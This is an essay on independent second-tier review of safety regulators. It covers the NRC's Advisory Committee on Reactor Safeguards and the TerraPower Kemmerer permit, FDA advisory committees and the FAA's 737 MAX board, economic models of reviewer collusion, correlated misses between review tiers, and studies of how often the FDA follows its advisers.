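# Independent second-tier review of safety regulators: the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, its counterparts for drugs and aircraft, and a similar check on AI reviewers

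## What a second-tier review body is and how it works

A second-tier review body is a panel of experts, outside a regulator's chain of command, that reviews the staff's conclusions before the regulator makes a final safety decision. The United States has had one for nuclear reactors since 1947, and later set up others for medicines and aircraft. These panels read what the staff and the company have written, question both, and advise the officials who decide. They usually cannot approve or refuse anything themselves. Artificial intelligence may need a similar check, because the government institutes and outside teams that test the most capable models work closely with the models' developers.

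The reason for a second review is that first-tier reviewers may come to defend results that are partly their own work. These reviewers are the agency employees who examine an application and deal directly with the applicant, the company seeking approval. Over months, sometimes years, they meet with the applicant, agree on which tests will count, ask for further analysis, get some of it, and agree that the rest can wait. Their safety evaluation, the written findings on whether the application meets the safety requirements, therefore rests on many small agreements they made themselves. An engineer who accepted a test method in March will find it awkward to reject the method's result in November, because that would mean reopening an old argument with the applicant and explaining to a manager why the schedule has slipped.

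### Accommodation, honest agreement and error

The risk here is accommodation, which means that staff accept a weaker test, argument or condition than the evidence warrants because of their working relationship with the applicant or because of pressure to finish. A case counts as accommodation only if staff conceded too much and did so for one of these reasons.

Suppose a reactor design relies on the natural circulation of air to carry heat away from the vessel after a shutdown. The staff first ask for a large-scale test, but then accept a computer model that the applicant's engineers have compared with a smaller rig. If they accepted it because the model predicted the rig's behavior well and the design has more cooling than it needs, this is honest agreement, and a reviewer who had never met the applicant would probably accept it too. If they accepted it because they misread the rig's data,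 it is an error, and they would have made the same one with a stranger's data. If they still had the doubts that led them to ask for the test, but gave way because the company had been patient about many other requests and the evaluation was due at the end of the month, it is accommodation.

An outside reader can't tell these cases apart, because in each one the staff write in the safety evaluation that they find the model acceptable. The cases differ in whether the staff would have agreed on the same evidence without the relationship and the deadline. Nobody can test that on the staff themselves. The nearest practical substitute, though a rough one, is a panel that sees the same evidence but took no part in the negotiations. If the panel objects, the staff may have accommodated the applicant or made an honest mistake, or the panel may be wrong. Even if the panel agrees, both tiers may have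 missed the same thing because they relied on the same data, methods or assumptions, which is known as a shared blind spot.

Accommodation is also narrower than regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. A reviewer can accommodate one applicant on one test even if the agency hasn't been captured, and a captured agency may write rules so lax that its staff never need to bend them.

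### One reactor application through both tiers

TerraPower, a reactor developer, wants to build a plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming, around its sodium-cooled Natrium reactor. It needs two approvals from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors. The first is a construction permit, based on a preliminary design, and the second is an operating license, based on the final design. The NRC's staff examine each application, and the commissioners who head the agency decide whether to approve it. The second tier of review is the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which reports to the commissioners rather than the staff.

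TerraPower and the NRC staff were in contact well before the company filed its application. King (2025), in *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing*, the staff's account of the review for the commissioners, describes a long exchange of white papers and topical reports, each covering a single method or design question. The staff wrote a separate safety evaluation of every topical report and set limits on how the company could use it. These talks let the company find out early what the staff would want and let the staff learn an unfamiliar technology. In October 2023 TerraPower also asked the staff to assess whether its draft application was ready, according to the NRC's *Preapplication Readiness Assessment Report for Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1* (2024). The staff sent their report on March 19, 2024, and the company filed nine days later.

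In May 2024 the NRC staff accepted the application for detailed review and began questioning the company. The staff can send formal written requests or hold audits, in which they read the company's calculations and talk to its engineers. King credits "extensive use of audits", among other things, for the speed of the review. The staff were also reviewing 13 topical reports that the application depended on. By February 26, 2025, ahead of a March target, they had finished a draft safety evaluation with open items, meaning questions still to be resolved. The NRC's *Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Construction Permit Application Review Status* (2025) attributes the early finish to "productive interactions" with the company.

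The second tier, through an ACRS subcommittee, met on the application for five days in October 2025, about eighteen months after filing. TerraPower presented the application, and the NRC staff presented parts of their safety evaluation. The full committee's meeting that month was cancelled because of a lapse in federal funding, according to the ACRS minutes. The staff then sent draft chapters for the full committee's November 5 session, with a cover note warning that the text could still change because division managers and the agency's lawyers had not finished with it.

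The committee's formal product is a letter. It sent this one, *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2025), to the NRC's chairman on November 16. The members had reviewed selected parts of the staff's evaluation and concentrated on what was new: how the reactor controls heat generation, removes heat and contains radioactive material, and whether the overall safety case (the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough) could support a permit. They agreed with the staff and supported the permit, but listed eight areas that would need special attention at the operating license stage, including sodium fires, the validation of the passive cooling design and the size of the safety margins.

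The reasoning on radioactive material is an example of what such a letter contains. Earlier sodium reactors had a conventional containment structure. Natrium has a "functional containment", a set of barriers that are allowed to leak more than those in earlier designs and that include some components with no safety classification. This appears to be a weaker condition. The ACRS accepted it for the time being, reasoning that other improvements in the design should lower the total risk and that later accident analyses could confirm this. Elsewhere the members were blunter. They found the application unclear about very rare accidents whose consequences might rise steeply, and they noted that some complicated calculations came with no discussion of uncertainty or margin.

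The letter gives no ground for saying that the staff accommodated TerraPower on any of the postponed questions. As King points out, a construction permit does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant asks for that, so postponing questions is ordinary procedure. But accommodation would also most naturally take the form of postponement, since nobody has to concede anything outright. This makes the committee's list useful, because staff who review the operating license will find eight postponed questions on the public record, along with the names of people who expect answers.

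On November 19, three days after the date of the committee's letter, TerraPower replaced portions of two chapters of its safety report. The staff completed their safety evaluation later that month. In the December 18 paper to the commissioners, King restated the committee's conclusions and observed that the staff and the committee saw the same need for further justification later. On March 4, 2026, the NRC (2026) announced that the commissioners had authorized the permit, the agency's first construction approval for a commercial reactor in nearly a decade.

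The time each tier has matters as much as the order in which they review. The staff had the filed application for about twenty months and had been familiar with the project long before that, while the subcommittee had five days of meetings and whatever its members read at home. The staff also worked under visible pressure to finish. King counts the early completion among the agency's accomplishments and describes how the staff sped up the legal review by sending the lawyers only the chapters that seemed riskiest. That may well have been sensible management, but it made a check inside the first tier lighter before the second tier began.

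### Three kinds of panel

The ACRS is the oldest of the American panels and has the firmest legal basis. According to the NRC's *ACRS History*, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, set up a forerunner in June 1947 and merged it with another committee in 1953. Edward Teller, the physicist who chaired the forerunner, called it "about as popular—and as necessary—as a traffic cop", as quoted in Hossein Nourbakhsh's *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (Nuclear News, 2023). Congress made the committee a statutory body in 1957, after the Atomic Energy Commission had tried to keep the committee's unfavorable report on a reactor near Detroit confidential.

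Two sections of the Atomic Energy Act define the position of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Under Section 29, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appoints up to fifteen members for four-year terms, and the members choose their own chairman. They review the safety studies and license applications that the Commission refers to them, advise it on the hazards of proposed or existing reactors and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate, and take on other duties at its request.

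Section 182b, in the U.S. Code under *License applications*, makes referral to the second tier mandatory in certain cases. The committee must review every application to build or operate a commercial reactor and every application for a testing facility. It reviews a change to an existing permit or license only if the Commission specifically refers the matter. Its report becomes part of the public record of the application, except where security classification prevents disclosure. Under the NRC's own licensing rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, the agency likewise "shall" refer applications and "may" refer amendments.

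Other NRC regulations go beyond the statute. Applications to renew a license also go to the committee, under *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The committee can also take up matters that nobody has referred to it, a power called self-initiated review, which the eCFR's *Panels, Boards, and Committees* extends to generic questions and to safety items at nuclear facilities. Both provisions are still in force. Gayed (2026) reports in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* that a rule the NRC published in November 2026 will end the first and curb the second from February 2027, unless significant objections force the NRC to withdraw it.

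Members serve part-time, for about 100 days a year, and can be paid for at most 130, according to PolicyRisk's *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust* (2026), a summary of a call for candidates. The title is wrong to call the work unpaid, since section 29 provides a daily fee. Members come from industry, universities, national laboratories and government. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* describes their support office, which has an executive director and a technical branch. Members also have direct access to the commissioners, who make the decisions. Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that members briefed the commissioners in person in June 2026 on their recent technical reviews.

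The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices, has many committees rather than one, most of them covering a branch of medicine. Their members include physicians, scientists, patient advocates and industry representatives, though the industry representatives do not vote on drugs. The agency's staff and the company each circulate a briefing document and present at a meeting, where members of the public may also speak. The committee then usually votes on questions that the FDA has written, but the vote does not bind the agency. The legal requirement for committee review is much weaker than section 182b. For a drug with an active ingredient that the FDA has never approved, the agency must either refer the application to a committee before approval or explain in the approval letter why it did not.

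Anyone can compare a committee's vote with the agency's decision, but members vote only on the question the agency wrote. In a letter, a committee can raise points nobody asked about, although letters are harder to compare with the decision. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, interviewed 30 current and former FDA committee members in 2024, and 87% gave voting the top mark for importance, according to the group's *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. Members might be expected to value their own votes, so the figure is better evidence of how they see their job than of how well voting works.

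The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, and its technical advisory boards are temporary. The best-known one dates from 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The FAA asked the board to evaluate Boeing's redesign of the flight-control software involved in both crashes, and the agency's own work on it, before the airplane returned to service. The board's members came from the FAA, the Air Force, NASA and the Volpe center, a government transport laboratory. They were independent in that none had worked on the original certification, but some were FAA employees, which makes this a looser kind of second tier. In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress required the FAA to convene an interdisciplinary team of federal experts for each new type of large airplane.

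### Five powers

How much a panel can do about accommodation depends on a few powers that are largely unrelated to its members' intelligence.

| Power | ACRS | FDA advisory committees | FAA technical advisory board (737 MAX, 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the cases | Congress, for permits and licenses; NRC rules add renewals; the committee can take up some matters itself | The FDA, which must give reasons if it does not refer a drug with a new active ingredient | The FAA |
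| Who chooses the members | The Commission | The FDA | The FAA, with other federal agencies |
| Where the information comes from | NRC staff and the applicant, with help from the committee's own technical office | Briefing documents from FDA staff and the company; public speakers | The FAA and Boeing |
| Whether the advice is public | Yes, except for classified matter | Yes, apart from sessions closed to protect trade secrets and the like | In summaries that the FAA publishes |
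| Whether the agency must answer | Within 90 days on proposals for new rules; the same rule sets no deadline for letters on applications | It must record the reasons for its decision but owes the committee no reply | No fixed duty |

Who chooses the cases a panel reviews probably matters most. Agency staff who have conceded too much have the least reason to ask for a second opinion, and if they did not notice that they were conceding, they will not think to ask. A panel that sees only what the agency sends may therefore miss the cases it exists to catch. The ACRS is in a much stronger position on this point than its counterparts for drugs and aircraft.

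The three bodies' members are chosen in much the same way, because each agency picks the people who check its work. Where there is a safeguard, it is that someone other than the reviewing staff chooses them. The NRC commissioners appoint the ACRS, and they have an interest in hearing about staff mistakes before they sign.

Information is a weak point for all of these bodies, because none runs large experiments of its own and the applicant produces most of the data. The ACRS has also moved closer to applicants in one respect. Nuclear News describes preliminary meetings where the committee, like the staff, gets to know a design before the company files. These meetings lead to better questions later, but they also give the committee a little of the familiarity that a second-tier body is supposed to lack, though much less than two years of negotiation would.

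The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires panels of outsiders that advise federal agencies to have a charter, a balanced membership, open meetings in most cases, and records that the public can inspect. The act covers the ACRS and the FDA's committees, but not a board made up entirely of federal employees, as the FAA's was. It does not require agencies to follow the advice they receive.

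Advice is harder to disregard when the agency has a duty to respond, meaning it must answer the advice in writing. The NRC has a narrow duty of this kind toward the ACRS. Under the NRC's *Participation by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (1981), if the committee recommends that the NRC begin writing a new rule, the Commission must reply within 90 days and give reasons if it declines or defers. The idea came from the inquiry into the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An NRC paper on the inquiry's recommendations suggested 30 days as a reasonable period, but the final rule set 90. The rule does not cover letters about individual applications, such as the committee's letter on Kemmerer.

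On other matters the staff reply by custom, and their replies can lack substance. In 2014 the ACRS asked for a process that would let it choose which interim staff guidance to review before the NRC issued it, as it already could with the agency's regulatory guides. Satorius replied for the staff in *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Review of Interim Staff Guidance*. He did not fully agree to the request, but said the staff would "re-emphasize" an existing agreement to the offices concerned.

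The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a much stronger version. Congress created the board in 1988 to oversee the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons plants, and the president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent. The board cannot order anything, but the secretary of energy must accept or reject its formal recommendations in writing within 45 days, which the board can extend by another 45. If the secretary rejects any part of a recommendation, the board can reaffirm it, and the secretary must then publish a final decision with reasons and send it to Congress. The board is small enough to need outside help, and it can borrow expertise from the NRC's staff and the ACRS under an agreement that Doane (2019) presented to the commissioners in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Memorandum of Understanding*.

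### Courts, inspectors general and accident investigators

Courts and inspectors general also check regulators, but at different times and on different questions. A court acts only when someone sues, normally after the agency has decided. It reviews whether the agency followed the law and gave adequate reasons, and tends to defer to the agency on engineering. An inspector general audits how an agency runs its programs and investigates waste or misconduct, but does not ordinarily reassess whether a particular reactor or drug is safe.

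Accident investigators come closest in technical depth. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, examines designs in great detail, and the secretary of transportation must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. But it usually starts only after something has gone wrong, while the ACRS and the FDA's committees normally review a plant before it runs or a drug before it goes on sale.

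These bodies also act without waiting for a complaint. The NRC invited petitions for a contested hearing on the Kemmerer permit, where opponents could have challenged the application before administrative judges. According to King, nobody filed a petition. The ACRS still reviewed the application, because its review under section 182b does not depend on an objection.

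## Theory: when a second reviewer catches what the first let pass

Economists who study inspectors and auditors usually treat an over-friendly relationship with the inspected party as collusion in a three-level hierarchy. The principal, at the top, wants a job done but can't see how well it is going. The agent does the job and knows more about it. The principal pays a supervisor, who sits between them, to find out what the agent knows. In reactor licensing, the commissioners are the principal, the applicant is the agent and the NRC's staff are the supervisor. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; journal version 1986), Jean Tirole worked out what happens when the supervisor and the agent can make a private deal.

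### Collusion between supervisor and supervised

*Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee 2009) explains Tirole's model step by step. The agent's productivity is either high or low, and the principal doesn't know which. A highly productive agent could work less and pass for an unproductive one, so the principal has to pay him extra to work hard. Economists call this extra payment an information rent. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the agent's productivity and sometimes learns nothing. He can hide proof but can't forge it. If the principal sees proof of high productivity, the agent loses his rent. The agent will therefore pay the supervisor up to the full rent to hide the proof, and a supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by agreeing.

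For a reactor developer that wants to avoid building a large test rig, the rent is roughly the cost of the rig. Hiding proof here means that staff who doubt the cheaper test don't pursue their doubts.

Tirole's principal can respond by rewarding the supervisor for damaging proof and by cutting the agent's rent so that there is less to share. But finding proof is partly luck, so a cautious supervisor wants compensation for the uncertain income, and an agent with a smaller rent works less hard. Rewards solve the problem completely if the supervisor doesn't mind risk, but the principal can't use them at all if he can't bear any. Regulators are much closer to the second case, because they don't pay their staff a bounty for each defect.

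Accommodation also involves no cash and no enforceable contract, whereas Tirole assumes that the side deal is binding and frictionless. *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) allows for part of this by assuming that the supervisor enjoys only a fraction k of every dollar the agent gives up. The principal can then keep him honest with a reward of k times the rent. Friendly meetings and a deadline met are poor substitutes for money, so k should be small. But even a small k can sway staff if the agency offers them no reward for honest reporting.

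The models also differ on when the deal takes place. In Tirole's model, the supervisor looks first and then hides what he found. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a deal made beforehand, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look. This is closer to staff agreeing early on that a weak test will do. It is also harder for a second reviewer to catch, because a test that nobody ran leaves no suppressed result in the file.

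### When an occasional second check is enough

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) introduced a second reviewer into the theory. In its model, shareholders can use internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, or external auditors, who cost money and never collude. The best arrangement may be to send the external auditors at random. Harsher penalties for the manager can both help and hurt in this model, because a manager with more to fear will offer a bigger bribe, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent.

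Here the external auditor's disadvantage is cost, but outside reviewers often also know less. Suzuki observes that auditors with good access to information about a company also come under pressure to collude with it. In the Kemmerer review, too, the tier closest to the applicant had far more time with the application.

Let B be the value of the favor to the first reviewer, P the penalty if someone exposes him, and γ the chance that an incorruptible second reviewer examines the case. The first reviewer does better to refuse whenever γP is greater than B, so occasional checks suffice if the penalty is large relative to the favor. If the penalty is five times the favor, any chance of review above one in five is enough. If the penalty exceeds the favor by only a quarter, the second reviewer has to examine more than four cases in five. The second example is probably more realistic for a safety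 agency, whose staff risk embarrassment and a delayed schedule when a panel contradicts them, but rarely their jobs. Weak penalties are therefore a reason to make referral mandatory, even if no one's motives are in doubt.

The analysis changes if the applicant can corrupt the second reviewer too. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) begins with two corruptible reviewers who work at the same time and can't talk to each other. If their reports differ, the principal punishes the liar and rewards the other. If the penalty and the reward each exceed the bribe, each reviewer gains by telling the truth, whatever the other does. However, the principal has to pay for two reviews every time.

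The next question is whether the principal can send the second reviewer only sometimes, after the first has reported nothing wrong. Suppose the applicant gains 100 if a defect stays hidden, a reviewer who exposes a colleague earns 90, and the second reviewer comes half the time. Reviewers don't know whether they are first or second. If each expects the other to take a bribe, a reviewer who receives an offer has a one-in-three chance of being second, so refusing is worth a third of 90, or 30. The applicant expects to pay one and a half bribes on average and can afford about 67 for each. Any bribe between 30 and 67 therefore benefits the applicant and both reviewers. The size of the penalty doesn't matter, because when both reviewers accept, neither exposes the other.

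Their solution is to tell the second reviewer, some of the time, that he is second. He then knows that his predecessor lied and that he would gain 90 by reporting the truth. The applicant can't tell whether this reviewer knows, so he won't offer that much. The first reviewer now risks exposure, so the penalty can deter him. If the principal tells the second reviewer his position half the time, a penalty of slightly more than 210 prevents collusion in this example. Kofman and Lawarrée stress that the earlier failure holds only under narrow conditions, and that a reward larger than the applicant's stake would overturn it.

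A standing committee can't use this trick, because everyone knows it reviews second. Its value has to come from members who have little to gain from the applicant. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) show that an auditor can be completely useless if its independence is easy enough to compromise, and that even very stiff sanctions for fraud don't help in that case.

Two other results count against checking as much as possible. Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, finds that the frequency of audits makes no difference if a colluding auditor can conceal evidence but not forge it. Her model has no second auditor, so it can't show how often to use one. But safety staff who accommodate an applicant mostly leave things out, and that is the kind of collusion for which she finds frequency doesn't matter. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*,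 point out that a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones has to reward both for refusing bribes. Tolerating some collusion avoids that expense, but it weakens deterrence.

### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

In the prisoner's dilemma model, every reviewer who looks at a case sees the truth. Real reviewers miss things, and two reviewers often miss the same things. Let m1 be the share of serious defects that staff miss, and m2 the share that the committee would miss if it reviewed the same applications. The share that gets past both is

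m1·m2 + ρ√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is zero, a defect that escaped the staff is no harder for the committee to find than any other. If ρ is positive, the defects that escape the staff tend to escape the committee as well.

Suppose staff miss 20% of serious defects and the committee, which has less time, misses 50%. All figures in this calculation are illustrative.

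| Committee's role | Defects that pass if misses are independent (ρ = 0) | Defects that pass if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No committee | 20% | 20% |
| Reviews every case | 10% | 16% |
| Reviews a random quarter of cases | 17.5% | 19% |

A modest correlation between the staff's misses and the committee's removes most of the committee's value. If staff miss 20 of 100 serious defects and the committee would find 50 of the 100 working alone, it finds 10 of the staff's 20 misses when the two groups' errors are independent, but only 4 when ρ = 0.3. With these miss rates ρ can't go above 0.5, where the committee finds none of the 20. A panel of excellent reviewers may therefore add very little if it tends to miss the same defects as staff.

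This also means that reducing the correlation between the two tiers' misses can help more than reducing the committee's miss rate. If ρ stays at 0.3 and the committee's miss rate falls from 50% to 30%, 11.5% of defects still pass both tiers. If the committee's miss rate stays at 50% but its misses become independent of the staff's, 10% pass.

The committee and the staff can make correlated errors even without favors or deadline pressure. Committee members rely on much the same data as the staff, and they tend to read the staff's evaluation before forming their own opinion, so they start with the staff's idea of which questions are important.

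Other misses come from accommodation, and the committee has a better chance of catching these. If staff gave way on a test because of a long relationship with the applicant, a newcomer has no particular reason to repeat the mistake. But the newcomer will probably also miss a problem that staff never suspected because nobody had collected the relevant data. A second tier should therefore be better at catching concessions than errors of ignorance, provided the file still shows that someone had a doubt.

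The bottom row of the table shows how partial coverage reduces the benefit. Reviewing a random quarter of the cases gives a quarter of the benefit, which at ρ = 0.3 is one percentage point. This is still better than letting staff send only the cases they feel surest about.

### What staff do when they expect a second review

So far the calculation has treated the staff's miss rate as fixed. It may fall, because people take more care when they expect someone to check their work. Mookherjee describes a model by Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz in which employees work harder when a check is more likely. One supervisor can keep several employees working if they don't know when the supervisor will come, but employees who know exactly when will work only then.

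For a safety agency, this favors choosing cases at random and announcing the choice only after staff have finished. Suppose the prospect of review cuts the staff's misses from 20% to 15% in every case, including those the committee never sees. If the committee reviews a random quarter of cases and ρ = 0.3, about 14.5% of defects get through, compared with 16% if it reviews every case but the staff's habits don't change. Deterrence can therefore prevent more misses than detection catches, but the committee's own record would show almost none of that benefit.

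Adding a second reviewer might instead make people less careful. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to add guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. His main concern for review bodies is what he calls social shirking, in which people do less because they believe someone else will do the job. He also describes common-mode errors, where one fault disables every component at once, and overcompensation, where people who feel better protected take bigger risks. Commissioners might overcompensate by no longer asking their own questions once staff and committee agree.

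Shirking by staff can cancel out the benefit of a second tier. Suppose the committee that misses half of all defects, with ρ at 0.3, reviews every case. If staff relax as a result and miss 27% of defects instead of 20%, about 20% get through both tiers, the same as with no committee. If the two tiers' misses were independent, staff would have to miss 40% before the benefit disappeared, so correlation also reduces how much staff can relax before the committee stops helping.

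Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had public data on how strong the effect is, and showed how much Sagan's illustration depended on its assumptions. In that illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards provide no protection. If each new guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, total protection rises well above Sagan's peak and never collapses. With a 5% reduction, it approaches 100%. Even in Sagan's version, if the guards fail independently, two of them provide 84% protection against 75% for one, and the decline begins with the third. Applied to safety review, the pessimistic case is weaker against adding a second tier than against adding a third or fourth.

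Bunn also thought more guards might raise morale. Some guards at American plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay and fight. Similarly, a second reviewer could help an engineer hold firm in a long negotiation with an applicant. An engineer who expects the committee to ask about a missing test has a good reason to keep asking for it, and can blame the committee for the demand.

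Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of a guard force based on Sagan's three mechanisms. When terrorists could infiltrate the guards (a common-mode error), security fell as the force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation did not cause this reversal but left the system more vulnerable to it. The results show that Sagan's argument is coherent, but not how often it holds, because Ghaffarzadegan chose the strengths of the effects.

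Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, went further than Bunn and judged redundancy to have little relevance to nuclear security. One guard can't necessarily do the whole job, so a second guard is not a spare the way a backup pump is. The objection also applies to review panels. The ACRS reads only selected parts of the staff's evaluation and could not replace it, so staff who understand this have less excuse to be less careful. The temptation to rely on the committee is probably greatest on the few questions they know it will examine closely.

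### Advisers as a source of legitimacy

All these models assume that the agency wants to find its own mistakes, which political scientists have been less willing to accept. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, argued that scientific advisers do much more than supply or correct facts. The evidence behind a regulation is usually uncertain, and agencies and advisers have to settle between them which parts of a decision count as science and which as policy. The experts' approval then makes the decision harder to attack. On this view, a committee that almost always endorses the staff may be doing exactly what the agency wants.

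Susan Moffitt, a political scientist who studied the FDA, argues that agencies use public committees both to fill gaps in their knowledge and to protect their reputations. Her study of new drugs approved between 1986 and 2009, summarized in The Regulatory Review's *The Benefits of Public Advisory Committees at the FDA*, found that "priority" drugs, innovative products with less certain effects, were much more likely than others to go before a committee. This finding fits both motives equally well, because the drugs an agency knows least about are also the ones most likely to embarrass it.

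Reputation alone explains another of Moffitt's results less well. Among drugs that went to a committee, those reviewed by members without conflicts of interest were far less likely to need a new boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, or to prompt a safety alert after reaching the market. The economic models would predict this, since a reviewer with ties to the applicant has more to lose by objecting. But the study covered few committees, and the FDA may grant more conflict waivers in fields with few experts, where the drugs could be riskier to begin with.

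Agency heads may also want outside advice as a counterweight to their own staff. *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (2020) tests whether committee use varies with the agency's reputation and with how far the president's preferences are from those of civil servants and from those of Congress. An appointee who thinks the staff are too strict could use a panel to loosen their conclusions. The panel would formally be a second tier, but its corrections would favor the applicant.

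### What each theory predicts

If accommodation is common and panels catch it, the panels' objections should cluster around tests that staff first requested and then dropped, especially after long dealings with an applicant who had a lot to lose. The file should show that staff once shared the panel's doubts. Panels whose members have ties to industry should object less often, and more of the products they pass should later turn out to have problems.

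If shared blind spots are the larger problem, the two tiers will usually agree, and some of the worst failures will involve questions that neither raised. The people who find the defects behind those failures will tend to have different data from the reviewers, as accident investigators do.

The two effects on staff imply opposite outcomes when an agency stops sending cases to its panel. If the prospect of review made staff careful, their evaluations should get worse, particularly in the cases no longer referred. If it made them lazy, their evaluations should improve, and while the panel was active, their analysis should have been least thorough on the questions they expected it to take up.

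An agency that mainly wants legitimacy will refer decisions likely to attract criticism to a panel, whether or not they are technically difficult, and will word its questions so that the answers help its public case. It will cite advice that supports it and explain away the rest. When a panel embarrasses the agency, the agency can be expected to consult it less, if the law allows.

A low rate of disagreement fits several of these accounts. Staff may have done careful work because they knew the panel would read it, both tiers may have trusted the same flawed data, or the agency may have asked only questions it already knew the answers to. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by counting disagreements unless they also have some record of what the staff knew and when they stopped asking questions.

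## Counting votes: how often advisers and agencies disagree

Researchers have counted disagreements mainly at the FDA, because its committees vote yes or no on products that the agency then approves or doesn't. In the two largest recent counts, the agency acted as its advisers recommended 78% and 88% of the time. Both figures compare the advisers' recommendations with the agency's final decisions and leave out what the staff thought before the meeting, so they measure accommodation only indirectly.

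### Two counts of FDA votes

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 meetings from 2008 through 2015 at which committees voted on drugs or devices. They reduced each meeting to a single yes-or-no question and checked what the FDA had done within a year. The agency departed from the advice in 22% of cases. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reports that the agency was stricter than the committee in 62 of those cases and looser in 21.

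The FDA tends to be more cautious than its advisers about approvals but less cautious about safety actions, such as adding a warning or withdrawing a product. Brennan's figures imply that 61 of its approval decisions were stricter than the committee's vote and 9 were looser. The agency disagreed with 13 of 27 safety votes, and in 12 of those it had not taken a step that the committee favored.

A simpler description fits both groups. In 73 of the 83 disagreements, the committee wanted the agency to do something it still hadn't done a year later. Slowness could explain this pattern as easily as caution, and the FDA did later approve 29 of the 48 new products it initially held back.

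*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered 409 meetings from 2010 through 2021, all on prescription drugs. After excluding meetings without a relevant vote, ties, unclear outcomes and votes that a later meeting replaced, the study had 298 votes left. The FDA's actions matched 262 of them, or 88%. For new drugs, the study measured the outcome one year after the vote and again on November 30, 2022, an average of more than seven years after the vote.

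| First approval of new drugs | Favorable votes followed | Unfavorable votes followed | All votes followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) | 86% |
| By November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) | 88% |

By the later date, the FDA had approved a third of the drugs its advisers had voted against and all but 3% of those they had supported. Much of this difference comes from the passage of time rather than from the FDA giving favorable votes more weight. A company whose drug isn't approved can run another trial and apply again, so the number of approved drugs keeps growing in both groups. Each year the FDA therefore appears to have followed more of the favorable votes and fewer of the unfavorable ones, even if it never overrules its advisers on the same evidence. At least 12 of the 20 approvals that followed an unfavorable vote came more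 than a year after it.

But the advisers seldom saw the new evidence. Of the 26 drugs that the FDA eventually approved after an unfavorable vote, six went back to a committee and won its support. The other 20 reached the market without a second vote. The new data may have answered the committee's objections in many of these cases, but the FDA's staff and the company settled that between themselves, which is when accommodation is most likely.

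Some unfavorable votes were requests to wait. A committee asked the FDA to defer a breast cancer use of pembrolizumab until a trial had finished, and the agency waited before approving it. Committees also asked for delay on the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the trial results arrived. In a table of votes and approvals, all three count as departures from the advice, although the agency overruled its advisers only on selinexor and olaparib.

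### Why the two headline rates differ

The two studies disagree about whether the FDA or its advisers are stricter because they allow different lengths of time between the vote and the FDA's decision. In the study by Daval and colleagues, a year after the vote, the FDA had not approved 22 new drugs that received a favorable vote and had approved 8 that received an unfavorable one. The FDA was therefore stricter in 22 of the 30 disagreements, close to the three quarters that Zhang and colleagues reported. By November 2022, the counts were 5 and 20, so the FDA was more lenient than its advisers in most disagreements.

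But the wait explains little of the gap between 22% and 12%. For first approvals, the disagreement rate after one year was 21% in the older study and 14% in the newer one. Waiting until 2022 lowered the newer figure only to 12%, because agreement rose for favorable votes but fell for unfavorable ones, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

The type of question matters somewhat more. The FDA had departed from nearly half of the safety votes in the first study but from only 3 of 26 in the second, probably in part because label changes and withdrawals take a long time. But there were few safety votes, and leaving them out lowers the first study's overall rate only from 22% to 20%.

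The rest of the gap must come from differences in the periods, products and scoring. The first study included devices and the years 2008 and 2009. The second counted a meeting with several votes as favorable if the committee supported approval for at least one use, which makes disagreement less likely when the FDA approves a drug for a narrow group of patients. The published figures don't show which of these differences matters most.

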